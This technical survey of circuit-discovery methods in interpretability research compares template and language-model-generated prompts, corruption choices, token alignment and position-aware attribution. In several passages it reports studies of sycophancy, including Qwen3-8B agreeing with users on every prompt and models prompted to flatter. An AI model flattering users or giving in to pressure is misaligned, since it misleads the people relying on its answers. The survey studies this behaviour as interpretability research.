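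An expanded version of the paper, by Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), leaves CS1-Nat out of all model training and reports circuits for the template-based subsets. In a two-layer model, for example, EAP identified 14 attention heads that together recovered 85.4% accuracy on the simplest queries. The dataset could be used to compare the two sources of prompts directly, but these results come only from the templates.

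### Prompts in circuit studies of refusal and sycophancy

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for refusal and sycophancy in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took their prompts from existing collections, with 748 source questions for each behaviour. For refusal, they used harmful and harmless requests from PolyRefuse. For sycophancy, they used questions from the Persona Vectors data, each paired with an instruction to be sycophantic and an instruction not to be. They don't say who or what wrote the original text.

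The sycophancy circuit was very large. With the two instructions as the clean and corrupted versions, a circuit of 9,776 edges had a faithfulness of 17%, and one of 99,979 edges reached 77%, below the researchers' threshold of 85%. Sycophancy may involve a large part of the model, or the circuit may be large because the two instructions differ in much besides sycophancy and it has to include the edges that process those differences too.

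The studies compare as follows.

| Study | Source of the text | Number of items | What stays fixed | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, on a grid | 948 situations | Four personas | Directions and important heads |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 and Gemini, from examples | 500 requests | Three wrappers | Subspaces |
| Bohacek and colleagues | A language model that rewrites responses | Seven responses per prompt | The user's prompt | Features |
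| Quirke and colleagues, CS1-Nat | Gretel's models, on a grid | 100,000 requests | Table names and openings | No circuit from this subset |
| Pandey, factual prompts | Quiz questions in templates | 400 pairs | The sentence frames | Circuits |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | Existing collections | 748 questions per behaviour | The question, for sycophancy | Circuits |

The papers in this group used text that clearly came from a language model to find directions and features, but they found circuits with templates or with prompts whose authorship is not stated. One likely reason is that a direction can be computed from the activation at the last token of each prompt, so the positions of the earlier words don't matter. Edge attribution compares the clean and corrupted prompts at every position, so the two prompts have to line up, which is much harder to arrange with free text.

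### Four kinds of variety

Researchers usually generate prompts with a language model to get diverse data, but a dataset can be diverse in some ways and still repetitive in others. Four kinds of variety matter when searching for circuits, and each needs its own measure.

The simplest measure of word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a dataset grows, because common words keep recurring, so comparisons are fair only between samples of the same size. Long word lists like those of the MIB benchmark easily raise the ratio without adding new sentence patterns.

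A program can measure how varied the prompts' sentence structure is by replacing each word with its part of speech and counting the distinct patterns. "Mary gave John a book" and "Peter sent Anna a letter" then count as the same pattern. Structure matters most for circuits like the one for indirect object identification (IOI), whose attention heads respond to the order and repetition of names.

Researchers can measure how varied the prompts' topics are by labeling each prompt by subject. They can also convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the vectors are on average. Embeddings need no labels, but they also reflect format and wording, so a thousand prompts that begin with the same instruction will have similar embeddings even if their topics differ.

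**Difficulty.** A prompt's difficulty depends on the model being studied, so measuring it requires running that model, for instance to find the spread of logit differences across prompts. On Pandey's templates, Qwen3-8B agreed with the user every time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3.5% of the time, so the same prompts leave no room to raise sycophancy in Qwen and little room to lower it in Llama. In the data of Jain and colleagues, all three sycophantic personas scored at least 0.93 out of 1 for giving in under pressure. Nearly all of the situations are therefore easy by this measure, although they cover 64 combinations of context and pressure.

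### The effective number of frames

Counting sentence frames can mislead if some are much more common than others. A better figure is the effective number of frames,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of prompts that use frame $i$.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 IOI prompts that fall into four frames, with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability that two prompts drawn at random have the same frame is the sum of the squared shares, 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. The effective number of frames is 1/0.42, or about 2.4, so the dataset is about as varied in structure as one with between two and three equally common frames. A balanced set of 15 templates has an effective number of 15. The generated prompts could therefore be less varied in structure than the templates, even if they were all worded differently.

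The imbalance also affects the circuit, because attribution scores are averages over prompts. If an edge matters only for one of the rare frames, averaging divides its score on that frame by ten, and the edge will probably be left out of the circuit. The researchers could keep 100 prompts from each frame, which raises the effective number of frames to 4 but discards 600 of the 1,000 prompts. Asking the generator for more prompts with the rare frames would avoid discarding any.

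The effective number also depends on what counts as a frame. If the most common frame in the example has three equally common openings, and the researchers count these as separate frames, the effective number rises from 2.4 to 5.6 though the prompts are the same. It also doesn't measure how much the frames differ from one another. The 15 IOI templates are very similar in structure, so a generated set with fewer frames could still include constructions that the templates lack. An effective number is therefore useful only alongside the definition of a frame and a few examples.

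### How alike are language models' outputs?

A language model given the same request 1,000 times may produce the same few ideas repeatedly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that responses to real users' open-ended requests are strikingly similar, both within one model and across models. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" reportedly fell into two clusters.

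Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and disputed much of it. They had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to. These labels and three other kinds of analysis contradicted the claim that the metaphors form two clusters.

Their second objection is to the baseline, which was responses to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will nearly always resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, so almost any set of responses to a single prompt would look homogeneous by this standard. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the measured similarity to the shared prompt. Some extra similarity remains, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

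A circuit dataset needs a similar baseline. Situations about flattery at work will be close together in any embedding, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison would be with situations that people wrote from the same instructions. If the generated situations are more concentrated than those, the generator caused the difference.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increases measured diversity, contrary to the original paper's view that such methods are inadequate. This is encouraging for grids, which change the request from cell to cell. Researchers can also ask for several situations in one reply, so that the generator can avoid repeating earlier ones, or they can specify the sentence structures they want. Mixing generators, as Sharma and colleagues did, helps only to the extent that the models differ.

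None of these methods guarantees the kind of variety a circuit study needs. A broader range of topics can raise an embedding-based diversity score even if every prompt still opens with a character's name and ends with a dilemma. It makes sense to first choose a measure of variety based on what the circuit might depend on, then adjust the request until that measure improves.

### How natural is generated text?

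Prompts generated by a language model avoid some of the odd sentences that come from filling template slots at random, such as one that mentions a nail for sale at a car dealership. But fluent generated text can still differ from what people write, and common measures of text capture only part of the difference.

Harrasse and colleagues described the requests in TinySQL with three such measures. Rarity is the share of content words that are rare. Lexical density is the share of all words that are content words, so "Show me the salary from employees" scores 0.5, with three content words out of six. The Flesch reading ease score is higher for text with shorter sentences and fewer syllables per word. The TinySQL requests had higher rarity and density than most datasets for the same task, and lower reading ease than all the datasets in the comparison. Harrasse and colleagues suggest this is because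 synthetic requests contain so many table and column names. Since most of TinySQL comes from templates, the result is only weak evidence of how language models write.

These scores also don't measure naturalness directly. The standard formula gives "Show me the salary from employees" a reading ease of about 60. Replacing "employees" with "staff" raises it to about 88, although the two sentences are equally natural.

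Another common measure is perplexity, which expresses how well a language model predicts a text. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, about the same as if each token were one of three equally likely options. Very high perplexity can be a sign of garbled text. Low perplexity is weak evidence of naturalness, because clichés and repetition are also easy to predict. For example, a text that repeats one sentence ten times has a lower perplexity than the sentence alone, but is not more natural. Generators also tend to choose probable tokens, so their text may have lower perplexity than ordinary human writing when a similar model measures it.

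### Natural wording in an unnatural task

A prompt can read well and still set an artificial task. Jain and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to play a person with a given personality and react to a situation in character. A user who wants a chatbot to praise a business plan gives no such instruction. The model's internal states when it plays an agreeable character may differ from those when it gives in to a user.

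They tested this with 80 more situations, which they wrote by hand and presented without a persona. Each was meant to bring out either one kind of sycophancy, through pressure alone, or no sycophancy. At layer 18, a classifier trained on the persona prompts did no better than guessing among the three kinds, largely because the persona prompts shift all the activations by a similar amount, whatever the kind of sycophancy. After they corrected for this shift, the classifier got 58% right at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing. The model's activations thus seem to have something in common when it is told to be sycophantic and when it is pressured into it, but the two cases aren't interchangeable.

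Even this overlap may arise because the classifier detects what the situation is about instead of how the model is inclined to respond. In the new situations, a vulnerable person seeks reassurance when the intended response is warmth, and a hostile person threatens trouble when the intended response is conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect regularities in the situation text.

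A difference in style between template and generated prompts could shift the activations in the same way, and someone comparing the two directly might mistake this for a difference in how the model does the task. Pairing each clean prompt with a corrupted one of the same style removes much of the shift.

### When the studied model reads familiar text

The studied model may also respond differently to text generated by itself or a closely related model. It would probably have chosen similar tokens, so its predictions may be more confident than on human writing. Jain and colleagues generated prompts with an OpenAI model and studied a Google model, so the two are unlikely to be closely related. Sharma and colleagues mixed requests from GPT-4 and Gemini, and two of the six models they studied are from Gemma, Google's family of open models related to Gemini. Comparing results on the Gemini and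 GPT-4 requests in the two Gemma models, and again in the Llama and Mistral models, would show whether this relationship matters.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu went furthest, finding some of their circuits on text that the studied model itself wrote. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to each prompt twice, once normally and once while they steered its activations along a sycophancy direction. They then looked for the edges that carry the effect of steering, token by token, through these responses. A circuit of 2,998 edges had a faithfulness of 92%. Using the model's own responses makes sense because the researchers were studying how steering changes what it writes. They could test whether the same edges matter on less familiar text by repeating the search on human responses of similar length and content, and comparing any difference between the circuits with the noise floor.

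## How does the difference between paired prompts shape the circuit?

A component's attribution score depends on how much its activation changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the activation is the same in both, the score is zero, even if the model needs the component to do the task. A difference between the prompts that has nothing to do with the task will generally produce a nonzero score if it changes the component's activation in a way that affects the output.

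A circuit found with template pairs is more likely to miss necessary components, because the two prompts are almost identical. When a generator writes both prompts freely, the greater risk is that the circuit includes components that don't belong to the task.

### Components that a narrow pair misses

In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that recognises political leaders in general or makes the answer a country. Changing the second prompt changes which components patching finds. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with a prompt about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the sentence finds those that handle the language.

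The position of the change also matters, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Every activation before the first changed token is therefore the same in both prompts. In the usual IOI corruption, "Bob" replaces the second "John". Wang and colleagues' circuit includes heads that copy information about "John" onto the token after its first mention, and later heads use this copy to detect the repetition. Because the copy comes before the changed token, it is identical in both prompts and contributes nothing to the score.

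Zhang and Nanda measured how much it matters which tokens are changed in IOI template prompts. They looked for three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the second mention of the subject with the recipient's name, they detected only one of these heads with patching. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of patching. They recommend trying several corruptions, which is easy with templates.

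### What an uncontrolled difference adds

Suppose the prompts in a pair differ in more than one way, and a model's logit difference is the sum of three contributions. One component adds 3.0 if the prompt contains the right name, another adds 1.0 if the tone is warm, and a third adds 0.5 if the prompt is long. Because the contributions add up, each component's score is the amount its contribution falls from the clean prompt to the corrupted one.

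| Component responds to | Score when only the name changes (template pair) | Score when all three change (generated pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tone | 0 | 1.0 |
| Length | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 4.5 |

If the task is to find the right name, confounds account for 1.5 of the 4.5 logits in the generated pair, a third of the measured effect. Testing faithfulness on the same pairs doesn't reveal this, because adding a confound to the circuit raises the score. The name component alone reproduces 3.0 of the 4.5 logits, or 67%, so a researcher who requires 80% has to add the tone component, a confound, which brings the score to 89%.

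Whether tone is a confound depends on the task. In a study of flattery, warmth may be part of what the researchers want to explain. In that case, the template pair would wrongly give the component for warmth a score of zero.

A generator won't make the same accidental change in every pair. Suppose the clean prompt is warmer in 80% of pairs and the corrupted prompt is warmer in the rest. The tone component then scores 1.0 in most pairs and −1.0 in the others, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Adding pairs reduces the standard error of this average, from about 0.08 with 100 pairs to 0.008 with 10,000, but doesn't remove the effect of tone.

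If each prompt is the warmer one in half the pairs, the tone component's average score tends to zero. With 100 pairs it will still typically be off by about 0.1, but adding more pairs reduces this error. The scores also cancel only if they are signed. If researchers take absolute values before averaging, the tone component scores 1.0 however well they balance the pairs.

A similar confound arose in image generation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) used a language model to write pairs of image descriptions, then averaged the differences between their representations to get a direction for changing one attribute of an image. When the pairs for age also differed in gender, such as a young woman and an old man, the direction changed both. To remedy this, the study asked the language model for balanced pairs and used only the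 tokens relevant to the attribute. The study did not look for a circuit, but averaging differences over pairs is the same arithmetic.

### Changing only the contrast

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the contrast between prompts affects the circuits found in Gemma-2-2B. For each behaviour, they kept the target prompts fixed and varied the prompts they compared them with. The two sets of target prompts came from existing collections. One contained toxic passages from the web, and the other contained multiple-choice survey questions in which a user states an opinion.

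Their circuits connect sparse-autoencoder features in different layers instead of heads and MLP blocks. An edge is present in a prompt when two features are active together and point in similar directions. Its score is the share of target prompts that contain it minus the share of contrast prompts that do. This method uses no gradients, but the contrast has the same role as in attribution, since an edge equally common in both sets scores zero. They kept the 30 highest-scoring edges and used the features to steer the model away from the behaviour.

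The table gives each circuit's edge overlap with the original circuit, followed by the reduction in the behaviour after steering.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
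| Unrelated web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Random resplit of targets and contrasts | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

The last row gives a rough noise floor. For toxicity, the overlap with Wikipedia text as the contrast is only slightly below this floor, so the difference may be mostly noise. The overlap with web text is far below it, with the two circuits sharing only four of their 30 edges (an index of 0.07). Steering still kept about 70% of its effect. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that they average the directions of all the features in a layer, and this average changes less than the list of edges. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that two datasets lead to the same circuit.

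For sycophancy, the search failed completely with either kind of unrelated text. Only the target prompts were multiple-choice questions, so features for the question format could score as highly as features for sycophancy. This is an extreme form of the invented model's tone problem, because the confound was present in every comparison. The reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014 even when new contrast prompts came from the same source, although their circuit overlapped with the original about as much as the resplit circuits did.

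### Two ways to corrupt a multiple-choice question

Researchers disagree about what should change in a multiple-choice question. The MIB benchmark has two multiple-choice tasks. One uses a template that states an object's colour and then asks for it, as in "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" Mueller and colleagues can corrupt this question by changing the object, the colour, the order of the options or their labels. The other task uses school science questions from the ARC dataset, such as one about how a tiger gets its stripes. No simple rule could change the meaning of these questions because they share no template, so the benchmark changes only the order and labels of the options.

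In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) object that changing the labels, for example from A, B, C, D to 1, 2, 3, 4, yields a circuit made up mainly of edges that match an answer to its label. To find the edges that connect the question with the options, they use a corrupted prompt that keeps the options and replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

Much of this objection follows from how the attribution score works. The question comes before the options, so if only the options change, all activations at the question's tokens are the same in both prompts and score zero, including any that carry what the model retrieves about tigers as it processes the question. The objection is weaker when the order of the options changes. A component that marks the right option then marks a different position, so its activation changes and it can get a nonzero score.

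Replacing the whole question has the opposite problem. The corrupted prompt loses the original's topic, vocabulary and usually its length, along with the information needed to answer. Any component that responds to these changes and affects the answer then contributes to the scores. Unequal length also causes other difficulties. The new prompt doesn't always remove the answer either, because the options may reveal it or the model may favour one position. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right option 17 percentage points more than the average wrong one. Without the question, the lead rose to 39 points.

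In that case the denominator of the usual faithfulness formula is negative, so the formula gives odd results. A circuit of 250,000 edges scored 1.32 on this question. Wu and Barez therefore use a measure that penalizes scores above 1 as well as below it, which turns 1.32 into 0.68. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't fix a corrupted prompt that leaves the answer in place.

The two designs trace different parts of the same behaviour. Researchers can change the labels to study how a model turns a chosen answer into a letter, but they have to change the question to study how the model uses it. Wu and Barez base their argument on the design of the prompts. Comparing both kinds of circuit on the same questions would show how much they differ in practice.

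### Paraphrases from three sources

The same study uses paraphrases to find a circuit for one particular question. Wu and Barez score the edges on the original and on up to nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep the circuit that is most faithful on the original. Only some of the paraphrases come from a language model:

- For IOI, the "paraphrases" are nine other prompts from the template dataset. These generally have different names, so the right answer usually changes too.
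- For arithmetic, a program reorders the numbers in the sum or product.
- For ARC and for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-4o rewrites the question and leaves the options alone.

With the generated paraphrases, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on MMLU under the new measure. When edges were scored on the original question alone, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level. Some of the gain comes from making ten attempts and keeping the best. As a check, Wu and Barez also made ten attempts by adding random noise to the scores or by replacing random edges. On astronomy questions, both methods helped, but less than the paraphrases did.

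Averaging the scores over the question and its paraphrases did no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

Their evidence that circuits for different wordings share a core comes from IOI, whose prompts are built from templates. For one prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one averaged over 1,000 prompts, one from the prompt itself and five from its "paraphrases". All seven shared 66 edges. The comparison is only weak evidence about rewording by a language model, since the prompts differ mainly in the words that fill the template slots.

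### Noise instead of a second prompt

Some early studies avoided needing a matching prompt by adding random noise to the input vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the tokens with similar ones, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. With noise, certain middle MLP layers appeared especially important. With token replacement, this peak in importance was two to five times lower.

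On IOI templates in GPT-2 small, adding noise and replacing tokens detected different sets of heads. With noise, one head that normally helps to detect the repeated name appeared harmful. The name mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to the recipient's name, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. With token replacement, they attended as usual, but with the roles of the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise probably puts the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, and recommended replacing tokens where possible.

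According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers had largely stopped using noise by 2024. Someone with a set of generated prompts might still use it, because it doesn't require a second prompt and works on text of any length. Zhang and Nanda themselves allow it as an alternative when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens don't align, and both problems are common in free text.

More recently, Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, using standard template-based tasks, and found that the circuit changed with it. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They treat the strength as part of the research question, because the components that carry the effect of a small disturbance may differ from those that carry the effect of a large one. The same could apply to pairs of prompts, since rewriting a paragraph is a much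 larger disturbance than changing one word, and a generator may do either from one pair to the next.

The choice of corruption doesn't always matter this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models, which read sequences of amino acids, recognise repeated segments. It compared four ways of corrupting the repeat, including masking and replacement with similar amino acids. The method affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism, and the circuits found using similar amino acids were largely contained in the others. But all four methods targeted the repeat, while two freely written prompts can also differ in ways no one intended.

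### Keeping a generated pair minimal

One way to get varied text with a controlled difference is to have the generator write only the clean prompt and have a program edit it into the corrupted one. *CircuitKIT* can swap a name that the answer depends on, or replace a content word with another of the same part of speech after checking that the new word is also a single token. Rai and colleagues used fixed-format prompts and likewise changed only what the answer depends on, keeping the token length the same. A paraphrase with the same answer can't serve as the corrupted prompt because it keeps the task information, so any scores it produces reflect only the change in wording.

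A rule can also reject pairs that don't match. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that corrupts program-written logic problems and keeps a pair only if both prompts have the same structure. The procedure tries up to ten times as many problems as are needed. With text generated by a language model, such a rule would probably reject long and unusual sentences more often, removing some of the variety the generator was meant to supply.

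Editing also makes a fluent text less natural, because the rest of the text fits the original word. Suppose a generator writes "The soup was delicious, and I asked for a second bowl. Overall, the meal was", and a program replaces "delicious" with "awful". The request for a second bowl now makes little sense, but it still suggests a good meal. The corrupted prompt therefore keeps some of the information that the edit was meant to remove, and a component that responds only to the second bowl scores zero. Asking the generator for prompts with a single cue avoids this but makes the text plainer.

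In the most controlled version, the language model writes very little. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" to find steering directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied 100 subjects per concept, and a template turned them into pairs. The two sentences differ only in the last word, but they are short and stilted, and every pair has nearly the same form, so this is template data with a generated word list.

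Swapping roles within one text preserves more of the original wording. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for IOI by swapping the subject and the recipient in the second clause, so that the other name becomes the right answer. For multiple-choice questions, it reorders the options, which keeps the format familiar to the model. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 0.5B still answered every colour question correctly after the options were reordered, but it got only 52% right when random letters replaced the labels A to D.

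A program could swap names in generated stories in the same way. "Nina lent Omar a ladder, so the person who must return it is" would become "Omar lent Nina a ladder, so the person who must return it is", with the same words, tone and topic, and the same length if both names are single tokens. The method works best when the two people are interchangeable in the story. Otherwise the swap can turn "her brother Omar" into "her brother Nina", or have a patient examine a doctor, and the scores will include the model's response to the odd meaning. The generator therefore has to write scenes in which either person could plausibly play either part. Even then, a component that detects lending regardless of who lends has the same activation in both versions and is left out of the circuit.

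## What happens when prompts differ in length and structure?

Circuit studies may need prompts to line up token by token within each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, across the whole dataset, or both. Generated text doesn't always break both kinds of alignment. For example, swapping "Nina" and "Omar" in a generated story about a ladder leaves its length unchanged, so the clean and corrupted prompts still line up, even though the next story in the dataset may be twice as long and mention the borrower first.

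### Two kinds of alignment

The attribution score requires the clean and corrupted prompts in a pair to be aligned, meaning that corresponding words occupy the same positions. "Mary thanked John" and "Mary warmly thanked John" are not aligned. The third word is "John" in the first and "thanked" in the second, so the score would compare a name with a verb. Prompts of equal length can also be misaligned. "Mary thanked John warmly" has as many words as "Mary warmly thanked John", but only "Mary" is in the same position in both.

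Alignment across the dataset is position alignment, which prompts from a single IOI template have and which averaging by position requires.

If a language model writes only the clean prompts and a program creates the corrupted ones by swapping single-token names, token positions line up within each pair but not across the dataset. If the language model writes both prompts freely, token positions usually don't line up within pairs or across the dataset.

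### What goes wrong when scores are summed

Most automatic methods add up each edge's scores over all positions, so prompts don't need to be aligned across the dataset. Each edge gets one score, however long the prompt is, and is therefore in the circuit at every position or at none.

Haklay and colleagues identified two errors caused by summing an edge's scores across positions. First, positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores 2.0 at one position and −1.9 at another totals only 0.1, so it will probably drop out of the circuit. Second, weak effects can be overestimated. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions totals 1.5 and outranks an edge that scores 1.2 at a single position.

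They measured both errors with EAP on IOI templates in GPT-2 small. Their reference ranking added up absolute scores, which can't cancel. To measure cancellation, they compared it with a ranking that added signed scores within each prompt before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that used only each edge's largest absolute score in each prompt. To get a noise floor, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data. The table shows the share of top-ranked edges that differed.

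| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% is about 325 edges, so either change in method replaces about 56 of them, while resampling replaces about 12. The choice of method clearly matters, especially for the highest-ranked edges, which are the ones that end up in circuits. The comparison doesn't establish which ranking is best. Using only the largest score, for example, undervalues an edge that really contributes at many positions.

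Weak effects can add up over many more positions in a generated 100-token paragraph than in an IOI prompt, so overestimation could be worse.

### Scoring each position separately

To avoid both errors, Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which treats each component as a separate node at every token position. Edges between components at the same position get the usual attribution score.

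PEAP also scores the edges between positions, which run through the attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token to decide how much attention to pay to it, then collects a value vector from each. PEAP therefore gives each link between two positions three edges, for the query, the key and the value. To score the key edge from "Mary", it replaces only that key with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and computes

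$$(z^* - z) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the head's original output, $z^*$ is its output after the replacement, and $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. The calculation inside the head is exact. Only the effect of the head's output on the metric is an estimate.

Treating positions separately makes the graph much larger. For IOI prompts with the recipient first, the graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

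The greater-than prompts already align, so PEAP can average edge scores across them directly. On these prompts, PEAP found circuits that were about as faithful as EAP's with orders of magnitude fewer edges. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between positions includes each of its edges at every position, even where the edge contributes nothing.

### Labelling tokens by role

When prompts differ in length, PEAP needs some other way to match their positions. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. In a sentence about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both carry the label "subject", although one is a single word and the other is two. The method then works as follows:

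1. Score every edge at the token positions of each prompt.
2. Within each prompt, add up the scores of the edges that connect the same two components in the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over all the prompts.
4. Build a circuit in a simplified graph with one position per span. Start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, replace each of its edges with all the matching token-level edges in that prompt.

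Suppose a head's value edge from the subject to the last token scores 0.6 for "war", and 0.1 and 0.4 for the two words of "Black Plague". The total is 0.6 for the war prompt and 0.5 for the plague prompt, and the average is 0.55. If this edge is included in the circuit, the war prompt keeps one token-level edge and the plague prompt keeps two.

Step 2 is still a sum, so cancellation and overestimation can recur within a long span.

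### Having a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, do it. They gave Claude three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, and had it merge the three schemas into one. If Claude couldn't apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the sample prompts, it started again. It then used the schema to label every prompt in the dataset.

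A program checked whether each labelling was valid, meaning that the spans were in the right order and every token belonged to exactly one span. Haklay and colleagues dropped prompts without a valid labelling and accepted a run only if at least 90% of prompts had one. They did three runs for each setting and used the one with the highest share of valid labellings. That share was between 92.4% and 100% in the runs they used, compared with 48.1% in the least successful run. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two other models from 2024, did not meet the thresholds.

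A valid labelling can still put a word in the wrong span. To measure this, a person applied Claude's schemas to the templates by hand. Claude's labels matched the person's on between 81.5% and 100% of spans, depending on the dataset and the schema. Incorrect but valid labellings stayed in the data, since no general program can detect them.

Claude's first schemas did not reflect how the studied model processes the prompts. For the greater-than task, Claude put the whole start year into one span, although the answer depends mainly on the last two digits. Haklay and colleagues then used gradients to identify the tokens that most affected the studied model's output, and gave Claude this information. The new schema split the year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did.

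The researchers tested the circuits on three template tasks. The third, Winobias, measures gender bias with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". "She" refers to the doctor, but Llama-3-8B chose the nurse 65% of the time. They kept only prompts with this kind of error to find the components behind the bias.

The main measure was the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token. On all three tasks, circuits found with schemas reached high scores at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored positions. With the gradient marks, Claude's schemas did about as well as human ones on the greater-than task and on IOI in GPT-2 small, and slightly better on IOI in Llama-3-8B. On Winobias the two were comparable in the main run, but over three runs the human schemas generally did best.

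Unexpectedly, smaller Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer where the full model gave the biased one, and larger circuits increasingly reproduced the bias. The effect was strongest in circuits that distinguished between positions, so a small position-aware circuit can misrepresent the model's behaviour.

### Would schemas work on freely generated prompts?

The prompts in these tests came from templates, and a language model only labelled them. The IOI and greater-than prompts used the original templates, and the Winobias prompts used 33 pairs of templates with single-token professions. The "Black Plague" example is only an illustration, since every noun in the greater-than data has the same token length. According to Haklay and colleagues, two earlier position-aware methods, AtP* and sparse feature circuits, had even narrower tests, which used only fully aligned templates.

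Free text is hard to use mainly because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Even with templates, Haklay and colleagues had to split the Winobias data by which person is the right answer, just as they split the IOI data by name order. A generated story could mention the lender, the borrower and the reason for the loan in any of six orders. If these were equally common, 1,000 prompts would include about 167 in each order, and each order would need its own circuit. Researchers could combine the parts whose order varies into one span, but this mixes their signals.

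A schema also builds in assumptions about the task, because it determines which tokens count as playing the same role. The circuit can't show a distinction that the schema leaves out, such as one between the four digits of the year. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that schemas have no gold standard. They can compare schemas by the faithfulness and size of the resulting circuits, but a large circuit can be faithful even if its spans combine different roles.

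Dropping prompts that don't fit the schema would also remove some variety, as rejecting mismatched pairs does. Up to 10% of the prompts could be dropped in these tests, and the share would probably be higher in free text.

### Padding and discarding

Schemas don't align the two prompts of a pair. When the prompts differ in length, the CircuitKIT toolkit (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) can either pad the corrupted prompt by adding neutral tokens to its question or discard the pair.

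Padding the shorter prompt in a pair puts the final tokens in the same position, but some filler tokens then line up with meaningful words in the other prompt. The attribution scores will include the studied model's response to this difference. CircuitKIT discards pairs of unequal length by default to keep such spurious signals out of the scores.

Seth and colleagues tested this on 334 pairs of harmful and benign requests, but did not say who or what wrote them. The toolkit kept 265 pairs and discarded 69, or 21%. It would probably discard a much larger share of freely written pairs. If each prompt were equally likely to have any of 20 lengths, only 5% of pairs would match in length, and a researcher would need about 20,000 pairs to keep 1,000. A generator can produce that many, but the remaining pairs might still differ in word order.

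### Searching without corrupted prompts

Some methods avoid the problem by finding circuits from clean prompts alone. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted activations with noise. Each component or edge gets a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and its activation $h$ becomes

$$\lambda h + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as the component's activations across a batch of prompts. Training adjusts all the weights together. It tries to keep the model's output close to the original while adding as much noise as possible. The components or edges with the highest weights form the circuit.

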